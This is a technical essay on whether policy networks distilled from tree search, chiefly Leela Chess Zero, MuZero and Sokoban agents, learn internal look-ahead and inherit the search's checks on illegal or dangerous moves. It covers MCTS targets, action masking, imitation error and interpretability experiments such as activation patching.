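# Internal look-ahead in distilled policy networks, and whether the teacher's safety checks survive

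## Tree search, the network trained on it, and how to look inside

A policy network is a neural network that maps a situation to a probability for each possible move. Game-playing programs modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero combine it with a tree search, which explores possible futures move by move before the program makes a choice. The network's probabilities guide the search, and training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities more closely match the search's choices. This training is a form of distillation, in which a student (here, the network) learns to reproduce the choices of a teacher (the search).

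The search can examine hundreds of positions before choosing a move, while the student network must answer after a single pass over the current one. Trained networks still do surprisingly well. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) ran MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero, on Atari games with the policy network alone choosing the moves. It performed well, which they took as a sign that the network had internalised the benefits of search.

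It is less clear, though, which of the search's benefits the network keeps. A search finds lines of play that lead to good results and exposes attractive moves that lead to disaster. A network might learn to pick out promising moves without learning to test them. Anyone who then ran the network without the search would lose a protection they may not have known they had.

The most detailed evidence of internal look-ahead comes from chess and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Researchers have found representations of future moves inside the policy network of Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine of the AlphaZero type. Small networks that learned to play Sokoban contain plans that run dozens of steps ahead.

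### The network and the search

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and returns a probability for every move and a single number that estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The policy head is the part of the network that produces the probabilities, and the value head is the part that produces the estimate. Leela's value head returns separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Leela's search subtracts the loss probability from the win probability to get a number on the same scale.

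The search itself is Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS. It builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. A move here always means one action by one player, so the 1st and 3rd moves of a line belong to the player and the 2nd is the opponent's reply. For each move in the tree the search stores a prior P (the probability from the policy head), a visit count n, and the mean value Q of all the evaluations it has made below that move. It then repeats the same short routine, a simulation, many times over. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move of its training games. Its predecessor AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Each simulation has four steps:

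1. Select: start at the root and keep following the move with the highest score, until the path reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain.
2. Expand: add that position to the tree, with a branch for each legal move.
3. Evaluate: run the network once on the new position. The policy head supplies the priors for its moves and the value head estimates the result. If the game has ended there, the rules supply the exact result and the search skips the network.
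4. Back up: carry the result along the path to the root, adding one to each visit count and averaging the result into each Q. The sign flips at every move, because what is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

The score in the selection step is an estimated value plus an exploration bonus:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here N is the total number of visits to moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets the weight of the bonus. (In MuZero and Leela, c grows slowly as visits accumulate.) A move with a high prior and few visits gets a large bonus. As its visits add up, the bonus shrinks, and whether the search keeps choosing the move depends more on Q. At positions where the opponent is to move, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so visits concentrate on the replies that are worst for the player.

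After the last simulation, AlphaZero chooses a move using the visit counts at the root. In match play it takes the most visited move, while in training games it picks one at random in proportion to the visits. In training games it also adds noise to the priors at the root so that the search tries some unlikely moves.

### From 800 visits to a training target

Suppose a position has three legal moves, a capture, a quiet move and a sacrifice, and the policy head gives them priors of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Let c be 2 and unvisited moves start with a Q of zero. Suppose also that every visit to the quiet move returns 0.37 and every visit to the sacrifice returns 0.50.

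The capture is a trap. The search's first visit to it evaluates the position just after the capture and returns +0.40. The next three visits try harmless replies and return the same value. The fifth visit finds a reply that refutes the capture, so it and every later visit return −0.40.

At first the capture's high prior earns it more visits than either alternative, and the sacrifice waits until the 14th simulation for its first. After 16 visits the counts stand at 7, 6 and 3. The capture's mean has dropped to 0.06, and with a bonus of 0.60 it scores 0.66. The quiet move scores 0.37 + 0.34 = 0.71 and the sacrifice 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70, so the 17th visit goes to the quiet move. By the end of 800 visits the picture has turned over (figures are rounded):

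| Move | Prior P | Visits n | Mean value Q | Bonus | Score | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 0.60 | 40 | −0.32 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 5% |
| Quiet move | 0.30 | 120 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 15% |
| Sacrifice | 0.10 | 640 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 80% |

The three scores have met because each visit goes to the move with the highest score and lowers that move's bonus, which pulls the scores together. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved that the visit shares track the shares that maximise the expected value of the chosen move minus a penalty for straying from the prior. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) interprets these optimal shares as the ones at which all the scores are equal. The weight on the penalty shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a short search returns shares close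 to the network's prior, while a longer search increasingly follows the values it found.

The shares in the last column are the target distribution that the network is trained to match. The training loss is the cross-entropy, which is the sum of each move's target share times the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that move. In the example, the loss is 0.05 × 0.51 + 0.15 × 1.20 + 0.80 × 2.30, or about 2.05 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The lowest possible loss is 0.61, which the network would reach if it output exactly 5%, 15% and 80%. Nearly all of the excess comes from the sacrifice, so training mostly raises the sacrifice's probability and lowers those of the capture and the quiet move.

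Real figures are of the same order. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, reran the search that generated Leela's training data on 23,601 chess puzzles that Leela's network solves. The search used a median of 809 visits per puzzle, and on average 95% of them went to the right move. The network's cross-entropy against the targets from this search was 0.52 nats. This is lower than the minimum possible in the invented example only because the real targets are more lopsided.

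AlphaZero's full loss has two further terms: the squared difference between the value head's estimate and the game's result, and a small penalty on large weights. The two heads therefore learn from different evidence. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) points out that the policy target is available as soon as each search finishes, while the value target is available only when the game ends.

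A refuted move keeps some weight in the policy target, which matters for what a student could learn from it. In the example, the capture loses by force but still receives 5%, partly because its large prior keeps adding a bonus to its score and partly because MCTS averages evaluations. The capture's mean is still +0.24 after the visit that finds the refutation, and it reaches zero only at the eighth visit. Minimax, the classical chess rule that assumes the best reply throughout, would have lowered the capture's value to −0.40 at once. Silver and colleagues defend averaging by arguing that errors in a neural network's evaluations tend to cancel over a large subtree, whereas minimax passes the largest error straight to the root. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the averages converge to the minimax values in the limit, but 800 visits are some way short of that limit.

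The target also records little of the search. For the capture, the network receives only the number 5%, without the reply that refuted it or even the fact that there was a refutation. A small share may mean that the move loses, that it achieves little, or that the search hardly examined it. Grill and colleagues observe that the target improves on the prior only for moves that the search visited at least once. Nothing in the loss requires the network to find the opponent's reply. Training may produce a network that examines replies if that is the best way to predict the shares, but it may instead produce one that relies on some other cue if that cue needs less computation and predicts them nearly as well.

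### The parts of the teacher

We need a list of the teacher's abilities before we can ask which ones the student has learned. Some belong to the value-seeking part of the planner, which looks for lines with a high expected result. Others are safety checks, which test a candidate move and can rule it out whatever its estimated value.

| Part | What it does | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing moves | The priors from the policy head steer the search towards some moves and away from others | Value-seeking |
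| Estimating value | The value head predicts the result from each new position | Value-seeking |
| Examining replies | The search follows the opponent's strongest answers and carries the results back | Both |
| Applying the rules: legal moves | The program gives illegal moves a probability of zero | Safety check |
| Applying the rules: finished games | The exact result replaces the network's estimate | Safety check |
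| Explicit veto | A separate test strikes out moves that fail it | Safety check, absent from AlphaZero and Leela |

Schrittwieser and colleagues list three ways AlphaZero's search uses the rules: to work out the position after a move, to determine the legal moves there, and to recognise when the game is over. The test for legal moves comes closest to a veto. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest, so no estimate can bring an illegal move back, and such moves contribute nothing to the policy loss. The test for finished games is weaker. It prevents the value head from overrating a checkmated position, but the correct result is then averaged with the search's other evaluations. It also helps the search find high-value moves, since it confirms wins as well as losses.

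Examining replies is the most interesting entry because the same computation helps the search find good moves and reject bad ones. Before the search can recommend the sacrifice, it has to establish that the opponent's best reply does not save the game. When it finds the reply that refutes the capture, it acts as a safety check and overrules the network's favourable first impression. In both cases, visits gather on strong replies and the averages move. So even if a network turned out to represent the opponent's reply, we would still not know whether it uses the reply to confirm attractive moves, to reject them, or both. The check is also a matter of degree, since the capture retains 5%.

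A planner with an explicit veto, such as one for a driverless car, might instead discard every path that crosses an occupied lane before comparing the remaining paths for speed. Leela's teacher has no such module, so experiments on Leela cannot directly show how distillation would affect a dedicated safety component. They can show whether a network learns from its teacher to examine replies, and what it learns about the rules.

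A safety check also differs from what Sandmann and colleagues call a safety prior, a learned preference for safe-looking moves. A network with a strong safety prior might avoid sacrifices in general without examining what happens after any particular one. Its play would still look careful and be right in many positions.

### Look-ahead, plan and search

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes representing a plan from searching for one. It defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents a plan if a simple model can read the future actions from the network's internal state with sufficient accuracy, and if changing that state changes the plan accordingly. Search also requires the network to generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes at least roughly, and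 select the plan with the highest value.

Look-ahead is the least precise of the three terms, and Taufeeque and colleagues leave it undefined. In the chess literature it means using internal representations of future moves to choose the present one. A puzzle in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) helps separate the terms. White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White mates with a rook on h4. This sequence is the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. A network shows look-ahead if it represents the rook's arrival on h4 and uses that representation to choose the knight move. It has a plan if it represents the sequence of its own future moves. It searches only if it also represents an alternative line, compares the outcomes of the two, and rejects the worse one.

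Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a standard between these. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the plans influence its actions. Avoiding or improving a bad plan counts as evidence of evaluation, so an agent could qualify without representing two plans at once. Evaluation is the condition that matters for safety checks, because a network could represent an excellent line of play, and depend on it, without any process that would detect if the line failed.

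### Probes, patching and ablation

As a network processes a position, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers have three main tools for finding out whether these activations encode a future move.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a given fact from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of a Sokoban board, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Each of their smallest probes took only the 32 activations that one layer held for that square and chose among five possible answers, so it had 160 weights, too few to compute much by itself. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. It did far worse, so the network must have computed the information that the other probes used. Sandmann and colleagues used a different control, a probe trained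 on a network with random weights, which shows how well a probe can do when the network is untrained.

Even a very accurate probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. A probe could probably recover the number of pawns from almost any chess network, since the input contains it, but this would not show whether the number affects the choice of move. In Taufeeque and colleagues' work, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would leave each square, with an F1 score of 72 out of 100 (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found). When they edited the activations so that the probe would predict a different direction, the agent's behaviour changed to match in only 7% of cases. A probe for the movement of boxes scored 86, and the corresponding edits worked in 49% of cases.

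A failed edit is not conclusive either, because the edit may be clumsy. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later studied the same network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found individual channels of its memory that carry the agent's future movements, and edited those channels directly. These edits succeeded 53% of the time, against 21% for the older probe, on a more lenient measure that counts a success if the agent can be diverted in any alternative direction. They attributed the remaining failures to the fact that these channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. The 7% in the earlier study was therefore due partly to the method and partly to the network.

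Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information stored at a particular location by replacing the activations there with activations from another run. In the knight puzzle, the clean input is the puzzle position, and the corrupted input is a copy with one small difference, such as an added or missing piece, that changes the best move. The researcher runs the network on both, then runs it on the clean position again, replacing the activations for one square, say h4, in one layer with those from the corrupted run. If the probability of the knight move falls sharply, the network's choice depended on information stored at h4 in that layer. If it doesn't change, either that location held nothing relevant or the network had the same information elsewhere.

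What patching can reveal depends on how the board is corrupted, since a drastic change would disturb nearly everything. Jenner and colleagues generated many small random changes and kept those that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but barely affected that of a smaller, weaker network. The weaker network presumably shares Leela's simple pattern recognition, so these changes should mostly leave that unaffected. This filter makes the experiment more likely to pick out look-ahead but doesn't guarantee it. Jenner and colleagues report effects as changes in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a move's probability to the combined probability of all other moves. A drop of 1.5 would lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%.

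Ablation is a blunter method that sets part of the network to zero and measures what is lost. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues labelled 59 channels of the Sokoban network as carrying the paths of boxes and of the agent, and 37 as doing other work. They erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute it from the latest image of the board alone. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels. To check that the larger drop didn't come simply from erasing more channels, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%. Erasing only the stored values also addresses a second worry about ablation, that a network may fail because its activations no longer resemble any that occurred in training, whatever the missing part used to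 do.

The Sokoban agents are limited as evidence about distillation because they had no teacher. They are model-free: they learned from reward alone, with no built-in model of the puzzle and no search to imitate. In the set-up of Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, gained 1 for each box it put on a target, lost 1 for taking a box off again, and gained 10 for solving the level. No rule kept it out of a deadlock, a position from which the puzzle can no longer be solved. It could push a box irretrievably into a corner, and the only penalty was the loss of the rewards it could no longer collect. If such an agent avoids deadlocks, or abandons a plan that runs into a wall, then training on reward can produce something like a check from scratch. To find out whether a network can inherit a check from a search, we have to look at Leela, which had a search as its teacher.

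## What the training target tells the network about forbidden moves

A search that forbids some moves can pass the prohibition on to the network only through the visit shares. Leela's search forbids only illegal moves, but the same argument applies to a planner that vetoes dangerous ones.

### A verdict without a reason

Suppose the earlier position, with its capture, quiet move and sacrifice, has castling as a fourth candidate. Castling would win almost at once, and the search would value it at +0.90 if it could examine the move. But the king has already moved and returned to its starting square, so castling is illegal.

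Suppose the policy head gives castling a probability of 0.50, even though it is forbidden, and gives the other three moves 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The program removes castling and rescales the rest to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, which are the priors from the original example. The search then runs as before, and the target gives castling 0% and the other three moves the same shares as in that example.

If castling had been legal, it would have received about 96% of the 800 visits. But the search never evaluates castling, so the target would be the same if castling were worth −0.90. The target therefore doesn't record that the move looked good and the program ruled it out anyway, which is what distinguishes a veto from a low evaluation.

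A legal but bad move can get the same training target as a forbidden one. Suppose the position also has a legal blunder with a prior of 0.5%. Its exploration bonus reaches only 0.28 by the end of the search, while the other moves score about 0.51, so the search never tries it and its target is 0%.

At one time, a zero in Leela's own training data could presumably mean either an illegal move or a legal one that the search had not visited. Hanan (2018), in *Learning to favor legal moves*, asked on the project's mailing list whether the network was getting better at recognising legal moves or only at ranking them. In the discussion that followed, Trevor G noted that the project would have to start recording which moves were legal if it wanted to ignore illegal ones during training.

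A network can still learn the reason for a zero by comparing positions. In a game where the king has never moved, castling gets 96% with the same arrangement of pieces, and Leela's input includes the castling rights that explain the difference. But the training data must include such contrasts. If nearly every king that had lost the right to castle stood away from its starting square, the king's location would predict almost all the zeros, and a network that relied on it would fail when a king had moved and come back. And if forbidden moves were nearly always poor moves, a network that only estimated value would predict the zeros almost as well as one that had learned the rule.

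### The gradient with and without a mask

Whether the network learns anything from a zero also depends on how the program computes the loss. For each move i the network produces a raw score, or logit, z_i. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the target shares t_i add up to 1, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −Σ_i t_i log p_i = −Σ_i t_i z_i + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

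Differentiating with respect to the logit of one move, k, gives

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − t_k

A forbidden move has a target of zero, so the gradient for its logit is p_k, the probability that the network still gives the move. Training therefore lowers the logit in proportion to that probability. This gradient comes from the last term of the loss, which links all the moves because their probabilities must sum to one.

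With a mask, the program replaces the forbidden move's logit with negative infinity, or in practice a very large negative number, before applying the softmax. The move's probability is then zero whatever logit the network produced. Since the loss no longer depends on that logit, the logit's gradient is zero.

| Move | Target | Probability, no mask | Gradient, no mask | Probability, mask | Gradient, mask |
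|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castling (forbidden) | 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Capture | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.25 | 0.60 | +0.55 |
| Quiet move | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 | +0.15 |
| Sacrifice | 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.75 | 0.10 | −0.70 |

The loss in this example is 2.74 nats without the mask and 2.05 with it. The difference of 0.69 is −log 0.50, where 0.50 is the total probability the network gave to the allowed moves. In general, the unmasked loss equals the masked loss plus the negative log of this total probability. The extra term trains the network to keep its probability on allowed moves, and the mask removes it.

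In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) worked through the same effect for agents that learn from reward. In their example of four equally likely actions, the mask changes the gradient of an invalid action from −0.25 to zero. They also proved that masked training still follows a valid gradient for the masked policy, so the technique is sound as long as the mask stays on.

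Removing the mask after training can make a forbidden move likely. Suppose training adjusted each logit in the table separately until the masked probabilities matched the target exactly. The sacrifice's logit would rise and the capture's would fall, but castling's would stay the same. Without the mask, the network would then give castling a probability of 41%, compared with 47% for the sacrifice. Training without a mask would have pushed castling's probability towards zero.

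In a real network, the logits depend on shared weights, so training on allowed moves also shifts the logits of forbidden ones, in directions the loss does not control. A masked network can also learn about the rules from the targets for allowed moves. If the sacrifice works only because the opponent can no longer castle out of danger, its 80% share depends on the castling rule, and a network that has learned the rule will predict the share better.

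Leela has a mask of this kind. Jenner and colleagues describe a policy head that sets the logits of illegal moves to negative infinity before applying the softmax. Many moves need masking. *Chessformer* (2026), a paper on Leela's architecture, describes a head that scores every pairing of a starting square with a destination, 4,096 in all, not counting promotions. The *Alphazero Primer* from Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) counts 1,862 possible moves in the policy output.

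However, these descriptions concern the finished network and leave open whether the program also applied the mask when it computed the training loss. In 2018 it did not. Alexander Lyashuk, replying to Hanan, wrote that training pushed illegal moves towards zero probability, so the network gave them very little. If the later network was trained with a mask, the loss did not directly train it to avoid illegal moves. In both cases the mask rules out illegal moves during play, so Leela's games can't show whether its network would avoid them without the mask.

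Developers disagreed about whether to train the network to give illegal moves low probability or to mask those moves out of the loss. In *Policy network penalized incorrectly on invalid moves*, Timeroot (2018) objected that an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero without a mask in its loss was teaching its network how often a move is legal as much as whether it is good. Trevor G had tried both methods on Othello and Connect Four and found some evidence for each. Training illegal moves down might help a network understand the board, while masking might remove a bias against moves that are rarely legal. Trevor G warned that these findings might not carry over to Leela.

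### How MuZero learns the rules

AlphaZero masks illegal moves at every position in its search tree. An appendix to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* confirms that MuZero masks them only at the root, where it can get the list of legal moves from the real game. Deeper in the tree, MuZero has no access to the rules. It uses a learned model to predict an internal description of the next position from the current description and a move, and it doesn't mask any moves there.

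MuZero also doesn't treat finished games differently inside the search tree. It uses the value its network predicts, where AlphaZero would use the exact result, and its search may continue past the end of the game.

Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that the search can do without a mask below the root because the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. In training, the program runs the learned model for five steps along the moves of a real game and, at each step, compares the predicted policy with the visit shares from the search made at that point in the game. Each of those searches masked illegal moves at its root, so every illegal move has a target t_k of zero. The gradient p_k − t_k is therefore positive for illegal moves, and training lowers their probability as long as they remain in the softmax.

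Training treats the last position of a finished game as an absorbing state, meaning one the game never leaves. The value target stays the same whatever moves follow, so the network learns to keep predicting the game's result.

Rules learned this way are only approximate. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) translates the internal descriptions back into board positions and shows a search tree from Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row. Some branches put a stone on an occupied point, and others continue after the game has ended. The share of positions past the end of the game grew late in the game and in larger searches, because fewer legal moves remained to explore. The predicted values stayed accurate as long as the search did not go too far past the end.

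These lapses did little harm. MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also played Go as well as AlphaZero when both programs searched for ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. But the mask at the root prevented MuZero from ever playing an illegal move. Its success is therefore good evidence that a network can learn rules well enough to search with them, but much weaker evidence that the network could do without a veto on its final choice.

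### Taking the mask off after training

Huang and Ontañón tested that directly, with agents that learned from reward. They used µRTS, a simple real-time strategy game in which the agent gains a point whenever a worker harvests a resource and another when it brings the resource home. At each step the agent picks a square, and the choice is valid only if the square holds a unit it can command. A mask enforced this during training, along with a similar restriction on targets for attack. The researchers then ran the trained agents without the mask, in games of at most 200 steps:

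| Map | Average return with mask | Average return with mask removed | Choices of an invalid unit per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150 |

On the two largest maps, the agents lost more than half of their return and wasted most of their turns, but they had still learned something about which units were valid. The largest map has 576 squares and usually two units to command, so picking squares at random would give fewer than one valid choice in every 200. The agent made about 50 valid choices in every 200, assuming that its games ran to full length. A likely reason is that training raised the logits of useful units and left those of empty squares roughly unchanged.

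Huang and Ontañón also trained agents without a mask, penalizing invalid choices instead. On the three larger maps, none of these agents averaged a return above 1. The agents trained with a mask did far better, even after the mask was removed.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more severe failure. It counts an action as valid only if the action is possible and avoids catastrophic outcomes such as walking into lava, which makes its mask closer to a safety check. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the largest type of agent scored 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without it. An agent trained without a mask scored 43.9. The two studies differ in task, network and the consequences of an invalid action, so it is hard to tell why the µRTS agents kept part of their skill and the Craftax agents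 lost all of it. The number of forbidden options doesn't explain the difference, because the µRTS agents had far more of them.

Zabounidis and colleagues also compared the masked agents' network activations in states where a given action was valid with those in states where it was invalid. The correlation was 0.8 to 1.0 throughout training, so the networks barely distinguished the two kinds of state. This is expected when the loss does not directly train them to do so.

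Descending a staircase is invalid almost everywhere in Craftax, so training without a mask repeatedly lowered the probability of that action. Because the network uses the same weights in every state, the probability also fell at staircases the agent had not yet reached, from 1 in 43 to below 1 in 10,000 within 50 million frames of play.

Zabounidis and colleagues proved an upper bound of e^(−K)/n on this probability, where n is the number of actions and K is the push accumulated over training so far. The proof assumes that the policy computes its logits linearly from fixed features, that every invalid action is worse than some valid one, and that the new state's features overlap with those of states already visited. An agent in this condition has something close to a safety prior, because it has learned that descending is usually forbidden and applies that lesson even in states where it should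 descend.

Zabounidis and colleagues solved most of this problem by adding outputs trained to predict whether each action was valid. They kept the mask during training and took the labels from the function that produced it. At test time, the agent used these predictions in place of the true mask and scored 43.2. A training target made only of visit shares contains no validity labels.

### States that the teacher avoids

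A cautious teacher also affects which positions enter the training data. In the earlier example, the search visits the losing capture 40 times and examines positions in which the trap has closed. But Leela's policy head trains only on positions that occur in the games, as Sandmann and colleagues describe, so the search's results on how to play on from those positions are discarded.

Some bad positions get into the training data because the engine samples moves randomly in training games, but it samples less freely after the first moves, so later blunders are rarer. A planner that vetoed dangerous moves would supply no examples of the situations that follow them, unless outside events put it in one.

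The student will sometimes end up in such positions by mistake. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of making a forbidden choice at each step, independent of the other steps. The chance of at least one violation in 500 steps is then 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%, even though the student would score 99.9% on a test of single decisions.

Independence may be too kind an assumption, because one mistake can lead to states in which the student has had no training and errs more often. The standard result on this is due to Ross and Bagnell (2010). *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states it for a task of H steps and an expert that always makes the same choice in the same state. If the student departs from that choice with probability ε, its expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most an amount of the order of

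min(H, εH²)

Reward here is at most 1 per step, and Ross and Bagnell measure ε on the states that the expert visits. The square comes from the worst case, in which the student never recovers from its first mistake. That mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the student loses the reward from all H − t + 1 remaining steps. With ε at 0.1% and H at 500, the expected loss is about 107 steps of reward, compared with half a step if the student recovered immediately after every mistake.

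According to the same paper, no learning method can avoid the quadratic growth in every task, even if the student can act in the environment and consult the expert as it learns. Better results need further assumptions. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) considers a student that knows how each action changes the state, and gives a condition under which the student's loss would grow only in proportion to H. A policy network running without its search has no simulator to provide that knowledge.

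Another approach is to let the student act and ask the expert what the student should have done in the states it reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduces DAgger, an algorithm that does this. One of its tests was Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planner as the expert. DAgger can't avoid the worst case, but where recovery is possible, it gives the student examples of how to recover. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) derives guarantees for a version of DAgger that uses logarithmic loss, the same kind of loss that trains Leela's policy head.

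A tree search would suit this role well, since it can label any position it is given. AlphaZero's training partly uses search this way, because the search labels positions from games guided by the current network. But the search chooses the moves in those games and corrects many mistakes the network would have made alone. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied is further from this arrangement, because it learned from searches guided by an earlier model. When it plays without a search, its own blunders can lead to positions that neither the earlier model nor its search would have reached.

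## How Leela's network represents its own future moves

A training target made of visit shares does not include the later moves that determined the search's choice. If a network represents those moves, it must have learned to because they help it predict the shares or the result of the game. Jenner and colleagues found that in hard tactical puzzles, one of Leela's networks represents its own 3rd move, and that its choice of the 1st move often depends on that representation.

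### The network and its training

The network's name, T82-768x15x24h, gives its dimensions: 768 activations per square, 15 layers, and 24 attention heads per layer. The network is a transformer, like large language models. A language model keeps a separate set of activations for each token of text, and Leela's network does the same for each of the 64 squares of the board, treating each square as a token. Researchers can therefore examine the activations for h4 in layer 10 separately from those for every other square.

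Squares exchange information through the attention heads. For each pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information moves to one square (the query) from the other (the key). Each head has 64 × 64, or 4,096, of these weights, and the network's 360 heads together have about 1.5 million. The rest of each layer processes each square separately. This part is unusually small in Leela, so much of the computation happens in attention.

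The network's input gives the piece on each square, castling rights and similar facts. It also marks, for every square, which other squares some type of piece could reach from it in one move on an empty board, so the network doesn't have to learn this part of the geometry of chess.

The policy head computes a move's logit from the activations of only two squares, the one the piece leaves (the source) and the one where it lands (the target). This led Jenner and colleagues to their main hypothesis, that if the network ends up storing its present move on that move's squares, it might store future moves on their squares too.

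The network is literally a distilled policy, because it learned from an earlier Leela model's searches and not from games of its own. *Chessformer* describes a similar procedure for a later Leela network as distilling a search-augmented version of one model into another. In its early experiments, students reached almost the same strength whether the games came from a convolutional network or a transformer. *Chessformer* concluded that the teacher's strength matters far more than the type of network used in the teacher's search.

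Students of this kind play well without search. A bot using only the policy head of a slightly smaller Leela network has reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on the chess site Lichess, which Jenner and colleagues describe as clearly below the best human players but far above most amateurs. Later networks are stronger. The strongest Leela network in *Chessformer*, a transformer with 191 million parameters, solves 93.5% of a standard set of 10,000 puzzles without search.

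The original network receives the seven previous positions as well as the current one, so Jenner and colleagues would have had to invent a history for every board they altered. To avoid this, they first fine-tuned the network to play from the current position alone, and found that it was still as strong as the original. Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the main tests on the original network with full game histories and got the same pattern, so the fine-tuning doesn't explain the results.

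### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

In many positions a good player needs no look-ahead, because general principles or familiar patterns are enough. Jenner and colleagues wanted positions in which those would fail. They started from 900,000 puzzles on Lichess, each with a single winning move and a principal variation of at least three moves, and applied three filters:

| Jenner and colleagues kept a puzzle only if | Reason |
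|---|---|
| A much weaker network gave each of the player's moves in the principal variation a probability of at most 10% | Simple pattern recognition should not be enough to solve it |
| Leela's network gave each of those moves at least 50% | The researchers need to know which line the network might represent |
| The weaker network gave the opponent's reply at least 50% | There should be only one likely 3rd move to look for |

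The weaker network was Little Demon 2, a convolutional network with 390,000 parameters. Leela's has 109 million, by Jenner and colleagues' count. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set, passed all three filters. Most of the others failed because the weaker network could find the moves too.

In a post about the project, Jenner recalled that the first results on ordinary tactical puzzles were noisy and often small, and that they became cleaner as soon as the team discarded puzzles the weaker network could solve. This raises the worry that the researchers kept adjusting the data until look-ahead appeared. They report that they set the difficulty filter's thresholds by inspecting a few puzzles by hand and never tuned them on experimental results.

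Jenner and colleagues also kept only the puzzles the network solved, because they needed to know which line to test for. They point out that a puzzle has only one right line, while a network that fails it may be following any of many wrong ones.

The filters also raised the share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, from 47% to 83%. In these puzzles the player usually sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it, as in the earlier puzzle where the knight goes to g6, the pawn captures it, and the rook mates on h4. Sacrifices are presumably especially hard for the weaker network, so the difficulty filter favours them.

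### Making a small change that matters

Activation patching required a slightly altered copy of each puzzle with a different best move. When the team used another position from the dataset instead, many parts of the network seemed important and the test could not single any out.

For each puzzle they therefore generated a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving one other piece to an empty square. They then discarded illegal positions and any board that failed one of three tests:

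- Leela's probability for the original best move had to drop below 10%. Otherwise there would be no effect for patching to trace.
- The weaker network's log odds for that move could fall by no more than 0.2. A larger fall often meant that the change had spoiled the move for an obvious reason, such as a new enemy pawn attacking the square where the piece would land.
- The position could not become much better for the player according to Leela's value head. This excluded boards on which the old move was still good but a new one, such as capturing an exposed queen, was even better.

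They chose the remaining board that changed the weaker network's move probabilities least. In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, which lies between h4 and the black king. The change matters because it affects the rook's later attack, and it leaves the knight's landing square untouched.

### Patching the square of the 3rd move

Using the two boards, the researchers patched each square in each layer, one at a time, and measured how much the log odds of the correct move fell.

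In the knight puzzle, the most influential square changes with depth. In the early layers it is h6, as expected, because the two boards differ only there. In the late layers it is g6, also as expected, because the policy head computes the knight move's logit partly from the activations at g6. In the middle layers it is h4, where the rook will land two moves later, although nothing about the network's architecture makes h4 special.

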